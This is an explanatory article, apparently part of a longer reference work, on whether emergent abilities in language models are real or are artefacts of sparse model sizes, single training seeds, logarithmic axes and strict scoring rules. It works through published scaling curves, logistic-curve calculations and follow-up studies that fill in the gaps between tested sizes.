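# Sparse model sizes and random seeds as sources of apparent capability jumps

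## What does a curve of ability against model size show?

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. From 2020 onwards, researchers reported that some abilities appear suddenly as these models get bigger, with small and somewhat larger models failing at a task that a much larger one can do. The evidence is usually a graph of test scores against model size. Most of these graphs plot only a handful of models, often far apart in size, with one training run at each size. Researchers have since run experiments to find out how much of the suddenness reflects the abilities themselves and how much comes from testing so few models and training runs.

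### Size, compute and score

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training starts with random values for these numbers and changes them over many thousands of steps, so that the network gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The loss, the usual measure of the remaining error, falls as the predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a smaller model trained on more text can need as much compute as a larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier model Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train. In most sets of related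 models, parameters and compute rise roughly together, so a graph of ability against either has much the same shape.

A model family is a set of models that share a design, training text and a training method but differ in size. The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, covers smaller models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters as well as the main model of 175 billion. A curve meant to isolate the effect of size needs models from one family, because comparisons across families mix size with everything else that differs. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family beats chance while two larger models from other families, including GPT-3, stay close to chance. They give better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

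The score on the vertical axis comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for marking the answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents one called MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question offers four answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would get about 90%. A model with no ability therefore scores near 25% on a multiple-choice test like MMLU, but near zero on a test where it must write out the sum of two numbers.

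The horizontal axis is almost always logarithmic, so equal distances on it represent equal ratios. The distance from 1 to 10 billion parameters is the same as from 10 to 100 billion, and each factor of ten is called a decade. Jason Wei defends this choice in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that developers enlarge their models by multiples. A linear axis would also be hard to read. On one running from 0 to 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3 model, all the GPT-3 models up to 13 billion would fall within about the first 7%.

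Plotting model size on a logarithmic axis can also make steady improvement look sudden. For example, a score that rises by 0.45 percentage points per billion parameters would be 0.45% at 1 billion, 4.5% at 10 billion and 45% at 100 billion. On an ordinary axis this is a straight line, but on a logarithmic axis it looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers as a case of abrupt change. Accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The straight line in the example comes close to the last two figures, at 6% and 79%, but gives nearly 3% just below 6 billion, which is too high. Wei answers the general objection about logarithmic axes by redrawing another of the arithmetic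 curves on an ordinary axis. He still finds a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the logarithmic axis does not produce every jump.

### What counts as an emergent ability

A scaling curve plots a measure of performance against a measure of scale. Scaling curves for the loss are known for being regular. Ganguli and colleagues describe fits with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude, so developers can use small training runs to plan a large one. Scores on single tasks are often less regular, which Ganguli and colleagues compare to daily weather being harder to forecast than seasonal averages. One task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly.

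Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a scaling curve, they expect performance to stay near random up to some critical scale and to be well above random beyond it. Some other definitions require evidence about the inner workings of the network, but this one remains the most used in the academic literature, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

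One of the graphs that Wei and colleagues collected plots MMLU accuracy against training compute for three model families. The GPT-3 curve stays near 25%, then rises sharply at the largest amount of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured its points two years earlier. The models they labelled as having 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9% respectively. Another graph shows that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA family both score close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's scores start to rise at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion, so the critical scale can differ between model families even on the same task.

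### The line between the points

In their list of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues give 175 billion parameters as the scale at which MMLU emerges in GPT-3. That is the size of the smallest GPT-3 model that scored well. The next smaller model has 13 billion parameters, so the ability could begin anywhere between those two sizes.

The line joining the two points on the graph is a drawing aid, not a record of scores at the sizes in between. Its midpoint, on a logarithmic axis, would be a model with about 48 billion parameters and a score of about 35%, but the family contains no such model. Between the two measured points, the score might climb steadily from 26% to 44%, stay at 26% until 170 billion parameters and then jump, jump at 14 billion and then stay level, or rise, dip and rise again. The points also don't show where the rise ends, because 44% is far below what experts reach and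 the curve includes no larger model.

Even a point's horizontal position, which represents model size, can be uncertain. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models to outside users, and Hendrycks and colleagues took the smaller three to have 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) lists the four models on offer in March 2023 as having 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion. If these are the same four models, the largest model on the MMLU curve is about 26 times the size of the next largest, not 13 times.

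### What a seed fixes

Training a language model involves random choices, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same choices again. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed mainly determines the initial values of the parameters and the order in which the model sees its training text. In the software used to train the PolyPythias models, a new seed also changes which passages share a training sequence, because the program shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences. The model's size, the collection of text, the number of steps and all the other settings stay the same.

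Two seeds thus give two different models of the same size, and either could have been the one on the graph. The score can be written as *S*(*N*, *s*), where *N* is the size and *s* the seed. A claim about scale is a claim about *N*, such as that models of one size can do the task and models of another cannot. But a typical graph shows a single value of *S*(*N*, *s*) at each size, for whichever seed the developers happened to use. Wei and colleagues describe this accurately in the caption under their graphs: "Each point is a separate model". Such a graph is a single-run curve, and each of its points is one draw from all the models that the same recipe could have produced at that size.

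Using the same seed at every size does not remove chance from the curve, because each point is still a separate random draw. Networks of different sizes have different numbers of parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the starting values one seed produces at two sizes are not meaningfully related.

A longer test does not show how a second model, trained from another seed, would have scored either. As an illustration, an MMLU score near 25% on 14,079 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points if the questions are treated as independent. Ten times as many questions would reduce that error, but it measures only the uncertainty about the one model tested.

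Whether the random seed matters depends on the task. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes of Pythia, an openly published family that originally had one run per size, and found that accuracy on common benchmarks was largely stable across seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) also studied ten Pythia runs at each of those sizes, but looked at narrow skills such as continuing a repeated string. On that task, some of the smaller models succeeded while others of the same size never did. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded. These are small models, and Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task, although they report that the finding also holds with several. The finding still shows that one run does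 not always represent other models of its size.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues find that claims of emergence combine two properties. The ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once, and the model size at which this happens seems impossible to predict. They attribute both mainly to the scoring rule. If an answer gets credit only when every digit is right, steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden leap. They also name two shortages of data: too few test questions to detect the occasional successes of small models, and too few models at the larger sizes. The argument about scoring is still unsettled, and Berti and colleagues, among others, dispute parts of it. The shortage of models would remain under any scoring rule.

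Wide gaps between model sizes mostly affect how sharp a rise looks, because a graph cannot show a gradual climb that happens entirely between two neighbouring points. Testing more sizes within the gap might reveal a gradual slope, but would not necessarily make that slope predictable. Wei concedes that the improvement might well look smooth with enough sizes, but replies that "we don't have such fine-grained model sizes in practice." Even with them, he argues, performance would be flat below some size and rising above it, and nobody could forecast the rise by extending the flat part. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it concedes that the rise may not be sharp and defends only the claim that it is unpredictable. It also assumes that the score is truly flat among the small models, which a coarse test cannot establish.

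Differences between seeds also affect both properties, but in a different way. Suppose half of all runs at some size learn a task, and this share grows slowly with size. A single-run curve will then jump by the full height wherever a run fails and the run at the next larger size succeeds. Adding more sizes would make the curve go up and down rather than smooth it out. Zhao and colleagues argue that sudden breakthroughs in real scaling curves arise this way. If they are right, the size at which an ability first appears is partly luck and would shift if somebody trained the whole model family again. No extrapolation from single runs could predict that size precisely, though the chance of success at each size might be quite predictable.

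Sparse model sizes and random seeds need separate treatment. The arithmetic jump that Wei redrew lies between models of about 7 and 13 billion parameters, a factor of less than two, so a very wide gap in size cannot be what makes it look steep. But the curve has only one model, and so one seed, at each end of the jump. The MMLU curve has both problems, with a more than tenfold gap in size and again only one model on each side.

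Every curve of this kind therefore doesn't show how a model between the tested sizes would have scored, such as a GPT-3 model of 48 billion parameters on MMLU. It also doesn't show what the 13-billion or the 175-billion model would have scored if OpenAI had trained it again from a different seed.

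## How do wide gaps between sizes make a gradual rise look abrupt?

The farther apart the models on a scaling curve are in size, the less the curve shows about how an ability changes between them. The sizes that researchers trained and tested make up the curve's scale grid. The spacing ratio is the size of one model on the grid divided by the size of the next smaller one, so a family with models of 1, 2 and 20 billion parameters has spacing ratios of 2 and 10. A capability jump is a large rise in score between two neighbouring sizes, whether the ability changed gradually or abruptly between them.

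### The grids behind the early claims

The eight main graphs that Wei and colleagues collected cover five model families. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the sizes for GPT-3, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives them for DeepMind's Gopher. The sizes for LaMDA, Chinchilla and PaLM come from Wei and colleagues' own list.

The last three rows of the table cover open model families from 2025 and 2026, whose parameters anyone can download. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) lists the exact sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact sizes for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4.

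| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Spacing ratios | Widest gap (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.125, 0.35, 0.76, 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13, 175 | 2.8, 2.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.5, 1.9, 13.5 | 1.13 |
| Gopher | 0.044, 0.117, 0.417, 1.4, 7.1, 280 | 2.7, 3.6, 3.4, 5.1, 39.4 | 1.60 |
| LaMDA | 0.0021, 0.017, 0.057, 0.134, 0.262, 0.453, 1.1, 2.1, 3.6, 8.6, 29, 69, 137 | 8.1, 3.4, 2.4, 2.0, 1.7, 2.4, 1.9, 1.7, 2.4, 3.4, 2.4, 2.0 | 0.91 |
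| Chinchilla | 0.417, 1.4, 7.1, 70 | 3.4, 5.1, 9.9 | 0.99 |
| PaLM | 8, 62, 540 | 7.8, 8.7 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6, 1.7, 4.0, 8.2, 14.8, 32.8 | 2.8, 2.4, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 (dense models) | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 31 | 2.0, 2.7, 2.6 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 284, 1,600 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

GPT-3's models roughly double in size from one to the next until the last step, where the ratio is 13.5. Gopher has a wider gap, with no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues give 280 billion as the size at which truthful answering and MMLU performance emerge in Gopher, and both claims depend on comparing the models on either side of that gap. Those two models also differ in more than size. According to *Scaling Language Models*, the larger one has 80 layers (processing stages) against 32, and DeepMind trained it with smaller adjustments at each step and larger batches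 of text.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes in a footnote that researchers often test PaLM at only 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and that its performance at other sizes is unclear. The survey also repeats a finding that PaLM needs at least 62 billion parameters to do well on four benchmarks, including MMLU. With tests at only those three sizes, this finding shows only that 8 billion parameters were too few.

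LaMDA is the exception among the early families because Wei and colleagues had results for more closely spaced sizes. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, the largest of which is 17 times the size of the next. Wei and colleagues had thirteen sizes, and above 1 billion parameters each is at most 3.4 times the size of the one before. LaMDA's arithmetic scores start to rise at 68 billion parameters (69 in the table), and the next smaller model has 29 billion, so a tenfold gap cannot explain that rise.

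The gap is wider in training compute, though. The 29-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the next one on 292 billion, so compute grew about fivefold while size grew 2.4-fold. The step up to the largest Chinchilla model is more extreme, with about 10 times the size and 66 times the compute.

The newer families of small and medium models have more closely spaced sizes. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Qwen3 for studying the effect of size because its range is "highly granular", and contrasts it with Meta's Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Even in a closely spaced family, models can differ in design as well as size. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have 5 and 8 billion parameters in total, of which Google DeepMind counts 2.3 and 4.5 billion as effective. The 12-billion-parameter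 model also handles images and sound differently from the rest.

Comparisons among the largest open models also include few sizes per family. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers fifteen open models from eight families. Three of those families appear at only one size, which is over 700 billion parameters in each case. DeepSeek V4 appears at two sizes, which differ by a factor of 5.6 in total parameters but 3.8 in the parameters used for each token (13 billion and 49 billion).

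### The same curve at three sizes

Suppose a score follows a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that starts at 0%, is steepest at its midpoint and levels off at 100%. The transition width is the range of model size, in decades (factors of ten), over which a score goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise. If the width is one decade, a model at the 90% point is ten times the size of one at the 10% point, and few people would call the rise sudden.

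If the curve's midpoint is at 183 billion parameters, halfway between PaLM's two larger models on a logarithmic axis, the three PaLM sizes score 0.3%, 11% and 89%. The first two models can barely do the task and the third does it well, which looks like a capability jump. With the midpoint at 62 billion, the same curve gives 2%, 50% and 98%, which is nearly a straight line on the logarithmic axis. The curve is equally steep in both cases, and only its position relative to the three tested sizes has changed.

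Wide gaps between model sizes could affect which tasks researchers label emergent. Two co-authors on Wei and colleagues' paper sorted by hand the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models. They called a task emergent if it met the paper's definition, and smoothly increasing if scores improved predictably. If PaLM were the only model family tested, they would probably call a task smoothly increasing if the midpoint of its rise were at 62 billion parameters, but emergent if the same curve had a higher midpoint.

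The midpoint does not have to be exactly 183 billion parameters for the rise to look emergent. With a midpoint of 300 billion, the three scores are 0.1%, 5% and 75%, which is arguably a more convincing jump. Wei and colleagues report a real case in which PaLM's score on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences rose significantly from 62 to 540 billion parameters. There is no PaLM model between those sizes to show how the score rose.

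Adding models of 125 and 250 billion parameters to the family would make the rise look steady. If the midpoint is 183 billion, the scores from 62 billion upwards would then be 11%, 33%, 64% and 89%.

The rise looks abrupt because the graph shows two weak models followed by a strong one, with no middling score between them. The wide gaps do not make the plotted line too steep, because a line between two points on a smooth curve is never steeper than the steepest part of the curve between them. From 62 to 540 billion parameters, the line rises by about 82 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, while the underlying curve reaches about 110 at its steepest.

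GPT-3's results on two-digit addition show why the height of a jump is a poor guide to its steepness. With solved examples in the prompt, the eight models, from smallest to largest, scored 2.0%, 4.1%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. The last two rises are almost the same height, at 43.6 and 44.5 points, but model size roughly doubles during the first and grows more than thirteenfold during the second. For each tenfold increase in size, that is about 151 points in the first rise and 39 in the second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a "significant jump" between the two largest models across its arithmetic tasks, but on this task the rise one step earlier was steeper.

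### The largest rise between neighbours

The PaLM illustration is one case of a general formula. Write *x* for the base-10 logarithm of model size and *m* for its value at the midpoint. The logistic curve, as a share of the total rise, is

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*))),

where *k* sets the steepness. The curve reaches 10% at *m* − (ln 9)/*k* and 90% at *m* + (ln 9)/*k*. The transition width *w* is the distance between them, 2(ln 9)/*k*, which gives *k* = 4.39/*w*.

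Now take two neighbouring models *d* decades apart. The rise between them is largest when the midpoint lies exactly halfway, because shifting the pair in either direction trades a steeper stretch of the curve for a flatter one. The two models then sit at *m* − *d*/2 and *m* + *d*/2, and the rise between them is

1 / (1 + e^(−*kd*/2)) − 1 / (1 + e^(*kd*/2)) = tanh(*kd*/4).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 when *d* is 0 and approaches 1 as *d* grows. Since *k* is 4.39/*w*, the result depends only on *d*/*w*, the gap measured in transition widths. The table gives the largest share of the total rise that can fall between two neighbouring model sizes. Its figures are illustrative and calculated from the formula.

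| Spacing ratio | Width of half a decade | Width of one decade | Width of two decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 32% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 48% | 26% |
| 8.7 (PaLM, top gap) | 97% | 77% | 47% |
| 13.5 (GPT-3, top gap) | 99% | 85% | 55% |
| 39.4 (Gopher, top gap) | almost 100% | 94% | 70% |

Even when a rise is spread over a hundredfold increase in model size, 70% of it can fall in the gap between Gopher's two largest models. If each model were twice the size of the last, at most 16% of the same rise could fall between any two consecutive models.

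These are worst cases, but the best case on a sparse grid is not much better. It occurs when a model sits exactly at the midpoint of the rise and its neighbours are equally far away. The steps on either side of that model then each contain a fraction tanh(*kd*/2)/2 of the rise, which is 48% for a one-decade rise with PaLM's top spacing. The largest step on such a grid therefore contains between 48% and 77% of the rise, provided the grid covers all of it.

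The formula also applies to recent results on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the four dense Gemma 4 models score 37.5%, 42.5%, 77.5% and 89.2% in order of size. The middle two models differ by 35 points, and one is 2.7 times the size of the other. Over that size difference, a logistic rise from 0% to 100% with a width of one decade could produce a step of up to 44 points, so the 35-point step alone is not evidence of a sharper rise. Design differences between the models could also account for part of the step.

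Numerical measures of emergence also depend on which model sizes are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues use an emergence score from earlier work on BIG-Bench. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest task scores by the square root of the median squared change between adjacent model sizes, and is negative if the lowest task score comes from a larger model than the highest. A curve that is flat almost everywhere and rises once should get a high value.

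The measure is unreliable with only three model sizes. The illustrative PaLM curve that looks like a jump scores 1.6, and the one that looks like a straight line scores 2.0. Adding three tiny models of 8, 80 and 800 million parameters to the first curve, all with near-zero task performance, raises its value to about 350, although the rise itself is unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the measure only as a sign of possible emergence and also check tasks that people labelled by hand.

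### What two neighbouring points can establish

The gap between two model sizes can put an upper bound on the transition width. Suppose a score has made less than 10% of its total rise at 62 billion parameters and more than 90% at 540 billion, and never falls as size grows. The climb from 10% to 90% then lies entirely inside the gap, so the transition width is less than 0.94 decades. The two points set no lower bound, because a step and a steady ramp could both pass through them, and no statistical test on those points can distinguish the two.

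In many early claims of capability jumps, including those for MMLU in GPT-3 and Gopher, the first model to do well is also the largest. Performance may keep rising at larger sizes, so these results don't even give an upper bound on the range of sizes over which the rise occurs.

Intermediate scores can supply a lower bound on the transition width. GPT-3's two-digit addition is a useful example because its score reaches 100%. If the total rise is from 2% to 100%, the 10% mark is a score of 11.8%, almost exactly what the model with 6.7 billion parameters scored. The 90% mark is a score of 90.2%, which the family passes somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The transition width is about 0.29 decades if that happens just above 13 billion, and about 1.42 decades if it happens just below 175 billion. The measured points are therefore equally consistent with a climb over a doubling in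 size and one over a 26-fold increase.

Training a model in the gap narrows the range. In the PaLM case, a model with 183 billion parameters that scored near the floor or the ceiling would cut the upper bound from 0.94 to 0.47 decades. Two more models, each placed in the middle of the remaining gap, could reduce it to about 0.12 decades, a factor of 1.3 in size. Either a step or a ramp would still fit inside that gap. No finite grid can prove a discontinuity, because some gap remains however many models are added.

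A network has a whole number of parameters, and adding a layer adds many at once, so performance is defined only at separate sizes. It therefore makes no sense to look for a discontinuity in the strict mathematical sense. A claim of sudden emergence is meaningful if it is about the width of the transition, meaning that performance climbs over less than a stated fraction of a decade (a factor of ten) in model size. Testing that claim requires models spaced closely enough in size to measure a transition that narrow.

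### Sparse sizes and all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues name a shortage of large models as the third cause of apparent emergence, but they could not test this on GPT-3 because its available sizes were fixed.

In one experiment, researchers trained LeNets of different sizes to identify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. LeNet is a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. Accuracy on single images rose with size along an ordinary S-shaped curve. The researchers then gave a network credit only if it classified every image in a group of *K* correctly. If the images are independent, a network that classifies each one correctly with probability *p* passes this test with probability *p*^*K*. A network with 70% accuracy would therefore pass a ten-image test about 3% of the time.

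Under the new scoring rule, the smaller networks scored close to zero and the larger ones well above it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that this rise looks emergent, especially when there are wide gaps between the tested sizes. They compare it with a published GPT-3 curve in which only the largest model beat chance on a task about directions and positions in a text grid.

The experiment shows that an all-correct scoring rule and a sparse grid of model sizes can together make an ordinary learning curve look like a capability jump. But it does not show how much each contributes, because Schaeffer and colleagues do not compare a dense and a sparse grid under the same rule.

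A calculation can separate them in a simplified case where single-image accuracy follows the one-decade logistic curve from 0% to 100%, ignoring the 10% expected from guessing. The table shows the largest possible rise in accuracy between two neighbouring model sizes, again as an illustration.

| Scoring rule | Sizes a factor of 2 apart | Sizes a factor of 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| One image correct | 32% | 80% |
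| All ten images correct | 44% | 92% |

In this example, the wider spacing contributes far more to the abrupt look than the stricter rule does. Requiring ten correct images narrows the transition only from 1 decade to about 0.73 decades, and even much larger groups of images would not bring it below 0.70. The rule has a bigger effect on where the rise happens, moving the halfway point to a network four times as large.

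Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a language model with *N* parameters gets a single token right with probability exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), where *c* is a constant and *α* is negative. If an answer needs *L* correct tokens and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^*α*). Multiplying by *L* has the same effect as replacing *c* with a larger constant. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the curve for whole answers is therefore the single-token curve moved to the right, with the same shape and transition width. For example, if *α* = −1 and an answer needs five tokens, a model must be five times as large to get the whole answer right with the same probability as a single token.

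In this model, the scoring rule shifts the curve towards larger models without making the rise narrower. The flat beginning, which for single tokens may lie below the smallest tested model, then falls within the range of the graph. The climb moves towards the largest models, where the GPT-3 and Gopher families have their widest gap between sizes, so fewer points land on it.

The effects of the scoring rule and of gaps between model sizes also need different checks. Schaeffer and colleagues could test the scoring rule by rescoring GPT-3's existing answers with partial credit. Checking the effect of a gap requires training a model of an intermediate size.

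## What appears when the gaps between sizes are filled in?

The direct way to fill a gap in a scaling curve is to train more models of the same family at sizes inside the gap. In GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, the widest gaps end at models of 175 billion parameters or more, and few research groups can afford to train models near that size. Researchers have instead pooled models from many families, trained closely spaced series of small models, and tested large models repeatedly during training. Each method assumes that the models it uses can stand in for the missing ones.

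### Pooling model families

Open model families usually come in only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto got more points by putting 77 models from 21 families on one curve in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Some families perform much better than others at the same training compute, so compute would be a poor horizontal axis. Ruan and colleagues instead placed each model according to its scores on eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU.

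Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the rest. Principal component analysis looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that best separate the models. Three combinations capture about 97% of the variation in the eight scores, and the first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounts for nearly 80% by itself.

Write *S* for a model's three numbers, *C* for its training compute and *Y* for its accuracy on some new task. An observational scaling law then has two parts:

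*S* ≈ *θ*·log *C* + *ν*, with separate constants *θ* and *ν* for each family

*Y* ≈ *σ*(*β*·*S* + *α*), with the same constants *β* and *α* for all families

Here *σ* is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve of the previous section. The assumption is that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general abilities, so two models with the same *S* should get the same score on the new task, whoever trained them.

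Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the word and Persian tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then forecast the scores of 30 models trained with more. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that because many of the smaller models already had close to perfect scores.

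On all four tasks, the scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the forecasts for the stronger models were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute. In several cases the weaker models had scored only slightly above chance. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts were still accurate, so it is unlikely that they had just tuned the method to the earlier models.

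So the middling scores missing from the early graphs do exist, at least across families. It is harder to tell whether they exist within any one family, because the horizontal axis measures ability and not size. If a family's scores jumped on all eight benchmarks at the same size, its position on the axis would jump too, and the new task would still look smooth. Ruan and colleagues guard against this by showing that the general-ability number rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family, with an *R*² above 0.9 (a perfect line gives 1). That is a lenient test for families of three to five models. For example, three equally spaced models scoring 0, 25 and 100 give an *R*² of 0.92, although the second increase is three times as large as the first.

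Later studies mostly support comparisons across families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a form of loss and benchmark scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that observational laws predict better than laws based on compute or parameter counts. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) is a partial exception, because its own law, also based on a few underlying skills, did slightly worse than one that used only compute and a separate constant for each family. Much of the difference between families may therefore be a simple shift along the compute axis.

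### A closer series of small models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, trained seven models of one design, with similar proportions, from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters. The widest gap between neighbouring sizes is a factor of 3.0, at the bottom of the range, and the gaps narrow to a factor of 1.6 at the top. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained the whole series twice, once on program code and once on a mixture of code and ordinary text.

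Models this small almost always fail at hard tasks, and most would score zero on a test with one attempt per question. Hu and colleagues therefore let each model attempt a question repeatedly, with random variation in its answers, until it had succeeded once or twice. If a model succeeds *r* times in *K* attempts, its estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. They stopped at 100,000 attempts (10,000 for programming problems), so the method can detect success rates as low as one in 100,000.

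They expected the pass rate to follow exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)), where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are positive constants. This is the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, written differently. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log(pass rate)) = log *c* − *α* log *N*

A line through the six smaller models then gives a forecast for the seventh. Hu and colleagues made a second forecast by fitting each question separately and averaging the results. For questions that the small models never solved, the second method used the loss on the correct answer as a guide. The table compares both forecasts with the largest model's measured pass rates, with errors relative to those rates in brackets.

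| Task and training text | Measured | One line for the whole test | Each question separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval), code | 5.99% | 6.55% (+9%) | 5.99% (−0.05%) |
| Programming (HumanEval), mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% (+21%) | 4.40% (+3%) |
| Reasoning about dates, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% (+9%) | 0.35% (+2%) |
| Naming films from emojis, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% (−9%) | 0.31% (+19%) |

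Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05% error, the smallest of the eight, but the others are still respectable for such rare successes. The film task is the most informative because researchers often cite it as an example of emergence. On an ordinary graph, all seven models would appear to score zero on this task, but their pass rates rise steadily with size.

These experiments fill in the flat beginning of the curve but stop before the steep part, since the best score in the table is 6%. Results on single questions can show more of the curve. On one programming problem, the pass rates of the six smaller models were 0.4%, 5%, 35%, 36%, 57% and 80%. The rise is spread over a 43-fold range of sizes but is uneven, with a gain of 30 points between the second and third models and about one point between the third and fourth. On another problem, the three smallest models never succeeded and the largest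 of the six reached only 0.8%. An average over questions that become solvable at such different sizes will rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates in an invented format. On five of them, the line bent downwards because improvement sped up with size, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes to measure even after 100,000 attempts. Scores on the five accelerating tasks still rose smoothly, but a straight line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones.

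Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several steps to go right at once, the usual explanation for emergence on hard tasks, cannot produce acceleration in their sense. Suppose each step *i* follows the formula with its own constants. The pass rates multiply, so their negative logarithms add, and the left-hand side of the equation above becomes log(Σ *cᵢN*^(−*αᵢ*)). This curve flattens as *N* grows, because the step that improves most slowly comes to dominate the sum.

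Acceleration could arise if a network contained several mechanisms that can each solve the task, and the best one determined the outcome. The left-hand side would then follow the lowest of several straight lines, and a mechanism that starts badly but improves quickly would eventually become the best. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than a single line did, but this is weak evidence because the formula has four adjustable constants to the line's two, and there are at most seven points to fit. Hu and colleagues call their check of the idea superficial, and they did not try to forecast any of these tasks.

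Two later studies extend the repeated-attempts method. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies it to eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. The exponent relating success to training compute was about 0.15 with one attempt per problem and about 0.3 with 10,000, so how fast models appear to improve depends on how many attempts the tester allows. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a formula for programming problems that includes both compute and the number of attempts. With a single attempt, the formula reduces to the straight line of Hu and colleagues, with compute in place of model size.

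The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses mask the tiny improvements that repeated attempts would reveal on other tasks. So it cannot show whether the flat part of GPT-3's MMLU curve hides the same kind of slow rise.

It also assumes that small models behave like smaller versions of large ones, which may not hold if they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each training step adjusts the model. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could see no regular trend in the loss among the small models, and they needed 256 to see an accurate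 one. These results concern loss, not task scores. But a developer who tunes every size equally lightly will probably get small models that perform worse than they could, which would make the curve too low at its left end.

### Checkpoints as extra points

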